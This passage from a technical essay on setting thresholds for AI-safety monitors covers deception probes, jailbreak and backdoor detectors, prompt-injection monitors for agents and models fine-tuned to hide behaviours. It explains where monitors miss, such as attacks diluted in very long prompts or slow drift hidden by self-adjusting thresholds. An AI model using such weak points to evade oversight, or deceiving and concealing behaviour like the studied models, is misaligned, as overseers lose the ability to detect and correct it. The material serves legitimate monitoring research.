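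Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher demonstrated the problem in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, using data from 109 breast cancer patients. Their marker was the S-phase fraction, the percentage of tumour cells that are copying their DNA. They randomly reassigned the marker values among the patients 100 times, which removed any real relation with survival, and repeated the search for a threshold each time. They found a significant result in 44 of the 100 shuffled datasets.

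The search also exaggerates the size of the effect. None of the 100 estimates from the shuffled data was near zero, although the true effect was zero in every dataset. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals don't correct for this because they treat the cutpoint as fixed in advance. In simulations with 100 patients and no effect, these intervals contained the true value only 59.5% of the time. They performed well when the effect was strong and there was a real cutpoint in the middle of the range, so the method is least reliable when the evidence is weak.

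A search for an "optimal" threshold returns one even if no threshold exists. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* describes a simulation of 1,500 patients whose annual risk of death rises evenly from 0.01% to 15%. The risk has no jump at any value of the risk factor, but one cutpoint must still give the largest test statistic. A threshold sweep over neurons or responses has the same problem if researchers report only the threshold with the strongest effect.

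### Corrections, held-out data and preregistration

Statisticians have worked out how large the best of many test statistics tends to be by chance. Holländer and colleagues use a correction from Lausen and Schumacher (1992). Let z be the value of a standard normal variable that corresponds to the smallest P-value in a two-sided test, φ(z) the height of the normal curve there, and ε the share of patients at each end of the range whose values the search leaves out as cutpoints. The corrected P-value is approximately

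φ(z) × (z − 1/z) × ln((1 − ε)² / ε²) + 4φ(z) / z

In the breast cancer data, the best cutpoint was an S-phase fraction of 10.7%, with P = 0.007. This gives z = 2.70 and φ(z) = 0.0105. With ε = 0.1, the two terms are 0.107 and 0.016, and their sum, 0.123, is the corrected P-value. When Holländer and colleagues applied the correction to the shuffled data, the number of significant results fell from 44 to 5, as expected.

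The correction depends on the range of the search. If the search had covered only the middle half of the values and found the same cutpoint, the corrected P-value would have been 0.069. Researchers therefore need to choose the range before they see the results.

Correcting the P-value doesn't correct the overestimated effect size. Holländer and colleagues shrank the estimate and recalculated its uncertainty by resampling the patients and repeating the whole search for a cutpoint. In the original analysis, the estimated risk for patients above the cutpoint was 2.37 times that of the others (confidence interval 1.27 to 4.43). The new estimate was 2.10 (0.74 to 5.97), which is compatible with no effect.

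Published findings can also lose significance when their P-values are corrected for the search for a cutpoint. Altman corrected a breast cancer study that had reported P-values of 0.0224 and 0.0028 for two markers, and obtained 0.29 and 0.06. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* applied the search to one gene in three groups of patients with brain tumours. Correction raised the P-value for the best cutpoint from 0.0041 to 0.094 in one group and from 0.0295 to 0.498 in another. The best cutpoints were at about the 50th and 67th percentiles in these two groups and at the 25th in the third, where high activity of the gene appeared to be protective. A real threshold should have a similar position and the same direction of effect in each group.

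Correcting for a search over thresholds does not correct for other choices about which results to report. *PrognoScan*, a database for testing whether the activity of a gene predicts survival, searches for the best cutpoint and corrects for that search automatically. But a user who tests the same gene in several datasets or against several outcomes, and reports only the best result, needs a further correction.

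The kinds of analysis common in AI research often have no ready-made formula for correcting a P-value when several thresholds were tried. If there were only a few, researchers can multiply the smallest P-value by the number they tried, though this is usually too cautious because the tests are correlated. A more general solution is to shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole search on each shuffled dataset, and compare the best result from the real data with the best results from the shuffles.

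Researchers can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one part of the data and testing it on another. This wastes some data, and it works only if they don't change the threshold after seeing the test. Cross-validation uses the data more fully by choosing a threshold on some of the items, applying it to the rest, and then swapping their roles. In the simulations in *A simulation study of cross validation* (Faraggi and Simon, 1996), the ordinary search overestimated the relative risk by about 10%, while cross-validation underestimated it by at most 5%. New data are often easy to get in AI research, because a model can produce more responses on request, so there is less reason to choose and test a threshold on the same responses.

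Preregistering a threshold, which means recording it before the analysis, removes the need to search for one. *Associations Between Serum Bone Biomarkers in Early Breast Cancer* used a prespecified cutpoint of 70 for a blood marker that might predict whether cancer spreads to bone. The researchers then tried other values and found the strongest relation at about 64, which they judged close enough to 70. They kept 70 for the main analysis and reported the search separately. Readers can see that the original choice was reasonable, and the main P-value needs no correction for the search.

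### When the training labels depend on a threshold

Some probes learn from labels that researchers made by cutting another score. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict whether a language model is uncertain about an answer. They measured uncertainty by asking the model the same question ten times and grouping the answers by meaning. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

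−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If one answer differs in meaning from the other nine, the entropy is 0.33, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Kossen and colleagues used a threshold to label each question's entropy "high" or "low" and trained the probe on these labels. They did this partly because they ultimately wanted to predict whether an answer is correct, which is also a yes-or-no question, and partly to make the probe easier to compare with others.

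One rule picks the threshold that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible. For each possible threshold, it finds the mean of the scores on either side, adds up the squared distances of all scores from their group's mean, and picks the threshold with the smallest total. Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 2.3. An even split, with the threshold between 0.3 and 0.6, would label three questions "high" and give a total of 1.71. A threshold between 0.9 and 2.3 gives the smallest total, 0.61, so the rule labels only the last question "high".

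This rule doesn't use the correctness of the answers, so it can't inflate the result the way searching for the best cutpoint does. The choice of threshold still determines what the probe learns to predict. Kossen and colleagues compared their rule with an even split on longer answers from Llama-2-70B, and their rule performed similarly or slightly better. They also tried graded labels, which did not improve early results. These checks suggest that the choice isn't critical, but the comparison covered only two splits in one model, not a range of thresholds.

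For longer answers, they also removed training questions with entropies between the 55th and 80th percentiles, which gave a mild improvement, though they found this unnecessary for Llama-3-70B. Removing borderline cases from training can make the two classes easier to learn, but removing them from the test set would make the probe look better than it is, because it is most likely to get those cases wrong.

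The probes predicted the high-entropy and low-entropy labels with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, but even an AUROC depends on the threshold that produced the labels. The results for detecting incorrect answers depend less on that threshold, because Kossen and colleagues tested those predictions against correctness instead of entropy.

The label's name can also be stronger than the score justifies. *ShED-HD (2025)* describes applying a threshold to semantic entropy to produce "hallucination labels". If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is 0, so the label would be "no hallucination" at any threshold. Someone testing a probe trained on such labels should vary both the label threshold and the probe's output threshold, and check a sample of the answers against the facts.

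### How many non-members a false-positive guarantee needs

To keep the false positive rate below a limit, researchers need a calibration set of known non-members, such as responses that people have checked and found honest. Suppose they have 100 and set the threshold so that exactly five score above it. The false positive rate in this sample is 5%, but there is a 62% chance that the rate for all honest responses is above 5%. To guarantee the limit, researchers need to set the threshold higher to allow for sampling error.

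The safest threshold that a sample can provide is its highest score. Let α be the largest acceptable FPR, and let a be the score that exactly a share α of all non-members exceed. If the threshold is the highest of m independent non-members' scores, the true FPR is above α only if all m scores are below a. Each is below a with probability 1 − α, so the probability that all of them are is (1 − α)^m. For this to be at most δ, the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, we need

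m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. For a 5% budget, the formula gives 58.4, so at least 59 non-members are necessary.

| Largest acceptable FPR | Non-members needed, 95% confidence | Non-members needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Any guarantee at 95% confidence requires at least about 3/α non-members. A threshold set with so few is usually stricter than it needs to be. With 59 non-members, the average true FPR is 1 in 60, or 1.7%. In the earlier example with 100 deceptive responses, a threshold with that FPR would catch 45 of them, compared with 64 at an FPR of exactly 5%.

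With more non-members, researchers can set a lower threshold, such as the second- or third-highest score. If the threshold is the r-th highest score (an order statistic), the true FPR exceeds α only if fewer than r of the m scores lie above a. The number of scores above a follows a binomial distribution, so researchers can calculate the probability that this happens and use the largest r that keeps it at or below δ. For a 5% budget, using the second-highest score requires at least 93 non-members, and the third-highest requires 124.

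Gao applied this rule to four sets of data at 95% confidence. The upper bounds show how high the true FPR could be.

| Independent non-members | Threshold for a 5% budget | Upper bound | Threshold for a 10% budget | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | none possible | – | none possible | – |
| 69 | highest score | 4.25% | 3rd highest | 8.84% |
| 100 | 2nd highest | 4.66% | 5th highest | 8.92% |
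| 372 | 12th highest | 4.85% | 28th highest | 9.87% |

With 23 non-members, Gao's monitor raised no alarms because no threshold could meet either budget. Reporting a false positive rate of zero for such a monitor would be misleading.

The guarantee doesn't require the scores to follow any particular distribution. It holds even with tied scores, as long as only items scoring strictly above the threshold count. But researchers must finish training the probe before they set the threshold, and the non-members must be independent draws from the population to which the guarantee applies. Ten responses to the same prompt may provide little more information than one. The calculation also doesn't measure the TPR, so a threshold can satisfy the budget without identifying any members.

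### Alarms per step and alarms per task

An AI agent may take many steps to complete a task, and a monitor that scores each step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the FPR per step is p and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm and the steps are independent, 22.6% of five-step tasks will trigger at least one alarm, as will 40.1% of ten-step tasks and 64.2% of twenty-step tasks. If the steps are not independent, the rate for ten steps can be anywhere from 5%, when the same tasks trigger every alarm, to 50%, when no task triggers more than one. An operator therefore can't work out from the rate per step alone how many tasks people will have to review.

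False positives can also accumulate across latents. Aswal and Hudelot tested a filter that blocked a prompt if any of the 134 latents fired on any token. Each threshold was 3.5 standard deviations above the latent's mean, yet the filter blocked 91.2% of the harmless prompts. If the latents were independent, a 1.8% chance of each one firing somewhere in a harmless prompt would be enough to produce this rate.

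One solution is to make the threshold for each step stricter. If tasks have ten independent steps, the false positive rate per step has to be about 0.5% to keep false alarms to 5% of tasks. Guaranteeing that rate at 95% confidence requires 585 independent harmless steps, and the calculation fails if steps within a task are related.

Calibrating on whole tasks is safer. Researchers record the highest score in each harmless task and apply the order-statistic rule to those scores. This works however the steps within a task are related, because a task triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. A 5% budget requires 59 independent tasks, and scoring more steps from the same tasks doesn't reduce that number.

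Researchers also have to decide what counts as one task. In one of Gao's datasets, a unit is ten attempts by an agent at the same task, and a false alarm on any harmless attempt counts against the budget. That suits a system that retries its tasks, but the resulting threshold would be too strict for one that attempts each task once, even with the same probe and the same 5% budget.

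## Checking that a threshold still works on new data and new models

A calibration set justifies a threshold only for the population it was drawn from. If the prompts, users or model change, the same threshold can flag a different share of members or non-members. Threshold transfer means that a threshold set on one population keeps its intended error rate on another.

### Ranking failures and misplaced thresholds

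In the earlier example, honest responses have a mean score of 0 and deceptive ones a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows two possible results of applying this probe to a new model with the threshold originally set for a 5% false positive rate.

| Population | AUROC | Honest flagged at 1.64 | Deceptive caught at 1.64 | Deceptive caught after resetting to a 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
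| Original model | 0.92 | 5% | 64% | 64% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.92 | 13% | 80% | 64% |
| Mean for deceptive responses falls to 0.5 | 0.64 | 5% | 13% | 13% |

If all scores rise by 0.5, the probe ranks responses as well as before, but the threshold is now too low. Moving it to 2.14 restores both error rates. If the mean score of deceptive responses falls, the researchers need a better probe, because no threshold helps much. Catching 64% of the deceptive responses would mean flagging 44% of the honest ones.

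If the probe is tested only on deceptive responses, a misplaced threshold can look like an improvement, because the share caught rises from 64% to 80%. Telling the two failures apart requires labelled examples of both deceptive and non-deceptive responses from the new population.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a threshold catches every kind of member. If all members of some group score higher than exactly 94% of non-members, the AUROC for that group is 0.94, but a threshold with a 5% FPR catches none of them.

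*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use signals from inside a model to flag jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. For one family of jailbreaks, a detector on Llama-2 had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of them at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5.4%. Lowering the threshold raised the FPR to 7.6%, and the detector then caught all of them. A probe on Llama-3 caught none of the same family at the 5% FPR setting, but its AUROC was only 0.586, so its main problem was that it ranked these jailbreaks poorly against other prompts.

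### Changes in the scale of the scores

Scores can stretch as well as shift. In a normal distribution, 4.6% of items score above 2 or below −2 when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the scores stretch so that the standard deviation rises to 1.2, that share more than doubles to 9.6%. The ranking of items stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change and can't be used to detect the problem. The proportional increase is larger for stricter thresholds, with the share above 3 or below −3 growing 4.6-fold, from 0.27% to 1.24%.

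When researchers compare models, the same absolute threshold on a linear probe's score may not define the same category in each. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so if one model's activations are 20% larger than another's, its scores will also be more spread out. This is less of a problem for scores whose units mean the same thing in every model. For example, a retrieval score of 0.1 means that a head copied a tenth of the hidden sentence, whichever model it is in.

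Researchers can put two models on a common scale by measuring each score in standard deviations from the mean of a reference set, such as known honest responses to the same prompts. Standardising each model on all its own responses would also remove a real difference in how deceptive the models are.

The baseline can also change between uses of a single model. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input activates. The detector relies on a technique for speeding up text generation, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The score is the share of drafted tokens that the large model accepts, which usually falls when a backdoor activates.

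On ordinary inputs, the mean score ranged from about 0.68 for summaries to 0.83 for maths problems, so a threshold calibrated on maths problems could flag many ordinary summaries. Within each kind of text, the score still separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones well, with AUROCs of 0.965 to 1.000 for chat, maths and code and 0.874 for summaries.

Further training can change what a score measures. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models for five generations, each time on text that the previous generation had written. For comparison, they gave copies of the models the same amount of training on real text. They then applied sparse autoencoders from the original models to every generation.

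In Pythia-160M, reconstruction and sparsity grew steadily worse than in the comparison model. Retraining the autoencoder on each generation largely restored reconstruction. Classifiers that used all the latents also recovered, but those that used only the best one, two or five stayed worse.

Gupte and colleagues conclude that the information was still there but had spread over more latents. For example, if a concept's direction moves from one latent to halfway between two, each latent carries it at 71% of its former strength, though together they keep all of it. A new threshold on the original latent would not recover what that latent lost. The effect in Gemma 2 2B was less consistent and varied by layer.

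### An audit of activation monitors

Gao tested how well thresholds transfer by fixing them on calibration data and applying them unchanged to test data. The audit covered four monitoring tasks: recognising high-stakes inputs, predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, predicting whether an agent would follow instructions planted in a tool's output (AgentDojo), and predicting whether a web agent would fail its task. Some monitors used only activations, some only the visible text, and "joint" monitors used both.

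| Task and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% setting | Caught, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Caught, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activation | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
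| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| Web agent, activation | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

The monitor caught only 64% of high-stakes inputs at the threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, but its actual false alarm rate was 0.7%. If the scores of members and non-members were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.957 would correspond to catching about 78% at a true false alarm rate of 5%. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from the safety margin required when the calibration set has only 69 non-members.

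The refusal task had 372 calibration non-members, so its thresholds needed less margin. Of the 969 test requests, 207 also appeared in the training data, which could have inflated the monitor's results. On the other 762, the monitor caught 70.7% at the 5% setting, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, so the overlap made little difference.

The AgentDojo test had 38 cases with at least one unsafe attempt by the agent and 75 with at least one safe attempt, including 31 with both. The mean-activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 at the 5% setting and only four at the 10% setting. The AUROC compares single attempts, but a false alarm on any safe attempt counts against the whole case of ten attempts, so the threshold has to be above the highest safe score in nearly every case. Even if the population hadn't changed, the monitor would have raised no false alarms at the 10%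 setting about 6% of the time, so the test doesn't establish that its threshold was misplaced.

For the last-token monitor, a change in the population is much more likely. At the 10% setting, it raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases, when about four would be expected. Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more would be 0.0017 if the calibration and test cases came from the same population. A monitor that used only the visible text raised 15 false alarms, so the change wasn't limited to the activations. Despite its false alarms, the last-token monitor caught only 20 of the 38 unsafe cases, which suggests that its ranking was also inadequate.

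In the web-agent test, Gao's rule set no threshold, because there were only 23 calibration non-members.

The agent results come from two small tests by a single author, both using one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The AgentDojo test had fewer than the 40 unsafe cases Gao planned as a minimum. When Gao recalibrated the joint monitor for single attempts, it caught between 0% and 96% of unsafe attempts at the 10% setting, depending on which of ten random seeds produced them. The audit shows that a monitor with a good AUROC can still be a poor alarm, but not how often this happens.

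### Deception probes and new kinds of lies

In a 2025 study of strategic deception, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on pairs of contrasting prompts. They set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chats, which are easy to collect in large numbers, would exceed it. Honest answers to questions about a model's own misconduct may look more like deception than ordinary chats do, so this threshold does not guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1% on those answers.

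The study reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code for calibrating the threshold. After they corrected it, the share caught fell to 73.2%. Correcting the threshold does not change how the responses are ranked, so the drop would not have shown up in the AUROC.

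The result also depends on what counts as deception. In *AgentDecept*, a combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation still had an AUROC of 0.943, but at a 2% FPR it caught only 35.9% of the relevant task runs, compared with 56.8% for the falsification-only probe.

Cooney and colleagues also tested whether detectors that work on models told to lie still work on models trained to lie. They fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to make 13 versions, each with a hidden behaviour that it denied when asked. For example, one version translated into French as if the user were female, but answered that it did not know the user's gender when asked.

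They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR. For detectors that use activations or token probabilities, the median was 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models were told to lie and 0.50 to 0.65 for the versions trained to lie. A probe like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' was among those close to 0.50, which is what guessing would give. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so a value near 0.50 could come from poor ranking or from a badly placed threshold. If every response scored above the threshold, balanced accuracy would be exactly 0.50 even if the detector ranked the responses perfectly.

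A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours the language model, because Cooney and colleagues had used the same written reasoning to confirm that the trained models held the hidden beliefs. They needed to check this because a model trained to make false statements may believe them or repeat them by reflex. In a review of seven existing families of models trained to deceive, they found little evidence that most believed the opposite of what they said. A low detection rate on such models may therefore reflect wrong labels rather than a fault in the probe or its threshold.

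### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

An input's length can change its score even when the relevant part stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose each threshold using short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They then tested the probes on other data, including ordinary prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

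| Probe | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

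The first three probes have similar error rates on short prompts but fail in opposite directions on long ones. Averaging scores across all tokens dilutes the signal from a harmful request. If the request has 300 tokens and each scores 6 points more than an ordinary token, it raises the mean by 1.8 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but by only 0.002 in one of 900,000. The means of ordinary prompts probably differ by much more than that, so lowering the threshold would not help much.

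A maximum has the opposite problem, because each extra token is another chance of a high score. If token scores were independent and normally distributed, 3% of ordinary 1,000-token prompts would contain a token above 4, but virtually every 900,000-token prompt would. Raising the threshold to about 5.4 would lower the rate for the longer prompts to 3%, and tokens from an attack might still exceed it. The maximum probe's 82% false alarm rate could therefore be due to a threshold set too low. Error rates at one threshold can't confirm this, since they don't show how much the scores of ordinary and harmful prompts overlap.

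To address the problem, Kramár and colleagues changed how the probe combines tokens. Their rolling-attention probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It didn't need to be trained on long prompts, which raised the cost of training 22-fold. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

A probe can also pass uncertain cases to a language model. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of cases, and the combined error was lower than for either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. This method needs a threshold on each side of the uncertain range, and both can be misplaced. An attack diluted by a long prompt may score below the lower threshold, in which case the probe classifies it as harmless and doesn't pass it to the language model.

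### Recalibrating on representative data

The obvious fix for a misplaced threshold is to reset it using data from the new population. Tehabsim and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of doing this. They first set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. On ToxicChat, a set of such prompts, one detector's false alarm rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four models. Sampling error with 200 calibration prompts could plausibly push the rate up to about 9%, so it doesn't explain rates this high.

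The table shows the results for a linear probe, with the share caught averaged over twelve families of jailbreaks.

| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

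Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought the false alarm rate on new ToxicChat prompts close to the intended 5%, but the probe then caught 20 to 36 percentage points fewer jailbreaks. The higher detection rates at the Dolly threshold had depended on flagging far more ordinary prompts than the 5% limit allowed. Recalibration can correct the false alarm rate, but it doesn't change how well a detector ranks jailbreaks above ordinary prompts. At a stricter limit of 1%, no detector that used internal signals caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average, although the mean AUROC was as high as 0.962.

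The source of the calibration data mattered more than the amount. When the calibration sets were equally small, the threshold set on ToxicChat still gave fewer false alarms than the one set on Dolly. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, than from Dolly to either.

However, real traffic may contain the attacks that the monitor is meant to find. In the earlier example with 1% deceptive responses, someone who wants a 1% FPR but treats all 10,000 responses as honest would flag the highest-scoring 1% and catch 32 of the 100 deceptive ones instead of 37.

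### Separate thresholds for groups

If the baseline differs between kinds of input, a single threshold can keep the overall false alarm rate within its limit while most of the false alarms fall on one group. At the 5% setting in AgentDojo, Gao's text-only monitor raised two false alarms, a rate of 2.7%, but both came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.

Setting a separate threshold for each group would correct this, but each group would need its own calibration data. The 14.3% rate came from two false alarms, which implies that the test included only 14 Slack cases. To guarantee with 95% confidence that a group's false-alarm rate stays within a 5% budget, at least 59 non-members are needed for that group. With ten independent groups, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one exceeded its budget. Reducing that chance to 5% would take at least 103 non-members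 in each group.

Setting a separate threshold for each group also requires the operator to be able to identify the groups while the monitor runs. An operator can see a prompt's length or which tool an agent is using, so the maximum probe for Gemini could have a higher threshold for longer prompts. Separate thresholds by length would probably do little for the mean probe, because its signal is so diluted. Separate thresholds for maths and summaries would suit Wen and colleagues' detector, but a service that receives a mixture of tasks would first need to classify them.

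### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Some monitors adjust their threshold continuously to keep the alarm rate at a target. In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) analyses a common version. Let q be the threshold, α the target alarm rate and η the step size, which controls how fast the threshold adapts. After each item, the monitor updates the threshold:

new q = old q + η × (1 − α) after an alarm, or old q − η × α otherwise

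With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each item without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one item in ten triggers an alarm. The method needs no labels, which makes it attractive in deployment, but it controls the share of all items flagged rather than the false positive rate.

The difference matters if the behaviour becomes more common. In the example with means of 0 and 2, a monitor that always flags 5% of responses has a threshold of 1.70 when 1% of responses are deceptive, and it catches 62% of the deceptive ones. If the deceptive share rises to 10%, keeping the alarm rate at 5% raises the threshold to 2.27, and the share caught falls to 39%.

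Adding up the updates shows that, over any period, the number of alarms beyond the target number equals the change in the threshold divided by η. If all scores suddenly rise by 2, the warning eventually totals about 2 / 0.05 = 40 extra alarms, however long the change lasts. The alarm rate then returns to 10%.

If scores rise gradually by c per item, the alarm rate settles at α + c/η, as long as c is less than η × (1 − α). When c is 0.0005, the rate settles at 11%. After 16,000 items, the scores have risen by 8 standard deviations, but the monitor has raised only about 160 more alarms than the expected 1,600. A slow rise in scores can therefore become very large while the alarm rate stays near its target.

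An operator can still detect some slow changes in the alarm rate by accounting for the dependence between alarms. Each alarm makes the next one less likely, so the rate fluctuates less than it would if alarms were independent. Over 800 items, its standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.06 for independent alarms. In Atarmla's simulations, a test that used the smaller figure detected a steady excess of 1.2 percentage points in all 40 runs, while a test that assumed independence detected it in none. Neither test reported a change in 40 runs without one.

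Plotting the threshold itself would make its movement easier to see, but wouldn't show the cause. Suppose the operator accepts harmless drift of up to v per item in either direction. A harmful change that raises scores by 2v per item, combined with harmless drift of −v, looks exactly like harmless drift of +v. Atarmla proves that no test based on the scores alone can reliably catch such a change while keeping false alarms low for every acceptable drift. This is a worst-case result, so a test may do better if the operator knows which drifts are likely. The simulations used normally distributed scores and no language models.

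An operator can get the missing information from labelled examples, by keeping a fixed set of 50 responses known to be deceptive and periodically scoring them again with the current model and threshold. In the example where deception becomes ten times as common, the monitor would catch about 31 of the 50 at first and about 20 later, even though its alarm rate had stayed at 5%.

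## Comparing groups and reporting results without relying on one threshold

Even if a threshold keeps its error rate on new data, a different threshold could reverse the comparison between two models. Researchers can check for such reversals, average over a range of thresholds, or analyse the scores without a threshold.

### When one model has more flagged responses at every threshold

Let S(t) again be the share of a model's responses that score above t. One model has at least as large a share of its responses flagged as another at every threshold only if its S(t) curve is never lower. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance and use it to rank countries by poverty, because poverty lines can also change, as the World Bank's did in 2025. Atkinson (1987) and Foster and Shorrocks (1988) worked out when such a ranking holds across a range of poverty lines.

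Suppose model A's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and model B's have mean −0.2 and standard deviation 1.3. The table shows how many of 10,000 responses from each model score above each of five thresholds.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 4,389 |
| 0.5 | 3,085 | 2,951 |
| 1.0 | 1,587 | 1,780 |
| 2.0 | 228 | 453 |
| 3.0 | 13 | 69 |

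The curves cross at a threshold of about 0.67. Model A has more flagged responses at lower thresholds, and model B has more at higher ones, with about twice as many at 2.0 and five times as many at 3.0. Model A also has the higher mean. A model that dominates another must have a mean at least as high, so the curves must cross whenever the means and the counts at some threshold rank two models differently.

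It makes more sense to require dominance over the range of thresholds that someone might defend than at every conceivable threshold, because two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross somewhere. If nobody would set this probe's threshold below 1.5 or above 2.5, the crossing at 0.67 doesn't matter, because model B has more flagged responses throughout that range.

When the curves cross inside the range, economists use a weaker test. They add up how far each person's income falls below the line instead of counting the people below it. For a probe, the equivalent is the average excess over the threshold z, counting responses below z as zero. This equals the area under S(t) to the right of z. In the example, model B has the larger average excess at any threshold above about −0.34, because its highest scores are much higher. The test assumes that a one-point difference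 in score means the same everywhere on the scale, which is doubtful for a probe's output.

With real data, the curves are only estimates. To claim that model B has more flagged responses at every threshold in a range, researchers need a significant difference at each one. They don't have to correct for the number of thresholds, because the claim fails if any one of those differences isn't significant. They do need a correction if they claim only that the models differ at one or more thresholds. With 200 responses per model, the expected counts above 2.0 would be about 5 and 9, a difference too small to support either claim.

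### Areas under a curve

A single number can also summarise results across many thresholds. The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from strict to loose. The AUROC is the area under this curve, which equals the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. Half of that range is above 50%, which is too high for almost any monitor, so a probe with a high AUROC can still catch very little at the threshold in use.

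The partial AUROC covers only FPRs up to a limit α. Dividing it by α gives the average TPR in that range:

(1/α) × ∫ TPR(f) df, with f running from 0 to α

Suppose the scores that two probes, P and Q, assign to honest responses both follow a standard normal distribution. For deceptive responses, P's scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while Q's have a mean of 3.16 and a standard deviation of 2.

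| Measure | Probe P | Probe Q |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Average TPR for FPRs up to 5% | 48% | 71% |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 37% | 66% |
| TPR at an FPR of 50% | 98% | 94% |

The two AUROCs are equal because probe Q's advantage below an FPR of 20%, where the curves cross, cancels its disadvantage above it. The partial AUROC shows which probe is better for a monitor that allows few false alarms. However, someone has to choose the maximum FPR it includes, and a maximum chosen after seeing the curves can favour either probe.

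### Summarising circuits of many sizes

Research on circuits has moved from sweeping a threshold to averaging over it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with all the connections in a model and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the information passing through with what the model would have computed on a corrupted prompt, one that doesn't call for the behaviour under study. It then measures the KL divergence D between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced circuit H. ACDC removes a connection e for good if

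D(H without e) − D(H) < τ

ACDC removes more connections when the threshold τ is higher. On the task of completing a date range, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

The circuits at different thresholds need not be nested, because ACDC's decision about each connection depends on which ones it has already removed. Suppose that removing connection 1 alone changes the model's output by 0.02, removing connection 2 alone doesn't change it, and removing both changes it by 0.5. With τ = 0.01, ACDC keeps connection 1 and then removes connection 2. With τ = 0.03, it removes connection 1 and then keeps connection 2, because removing both would change the output too much, so the two circuits are the same size but share no connections.

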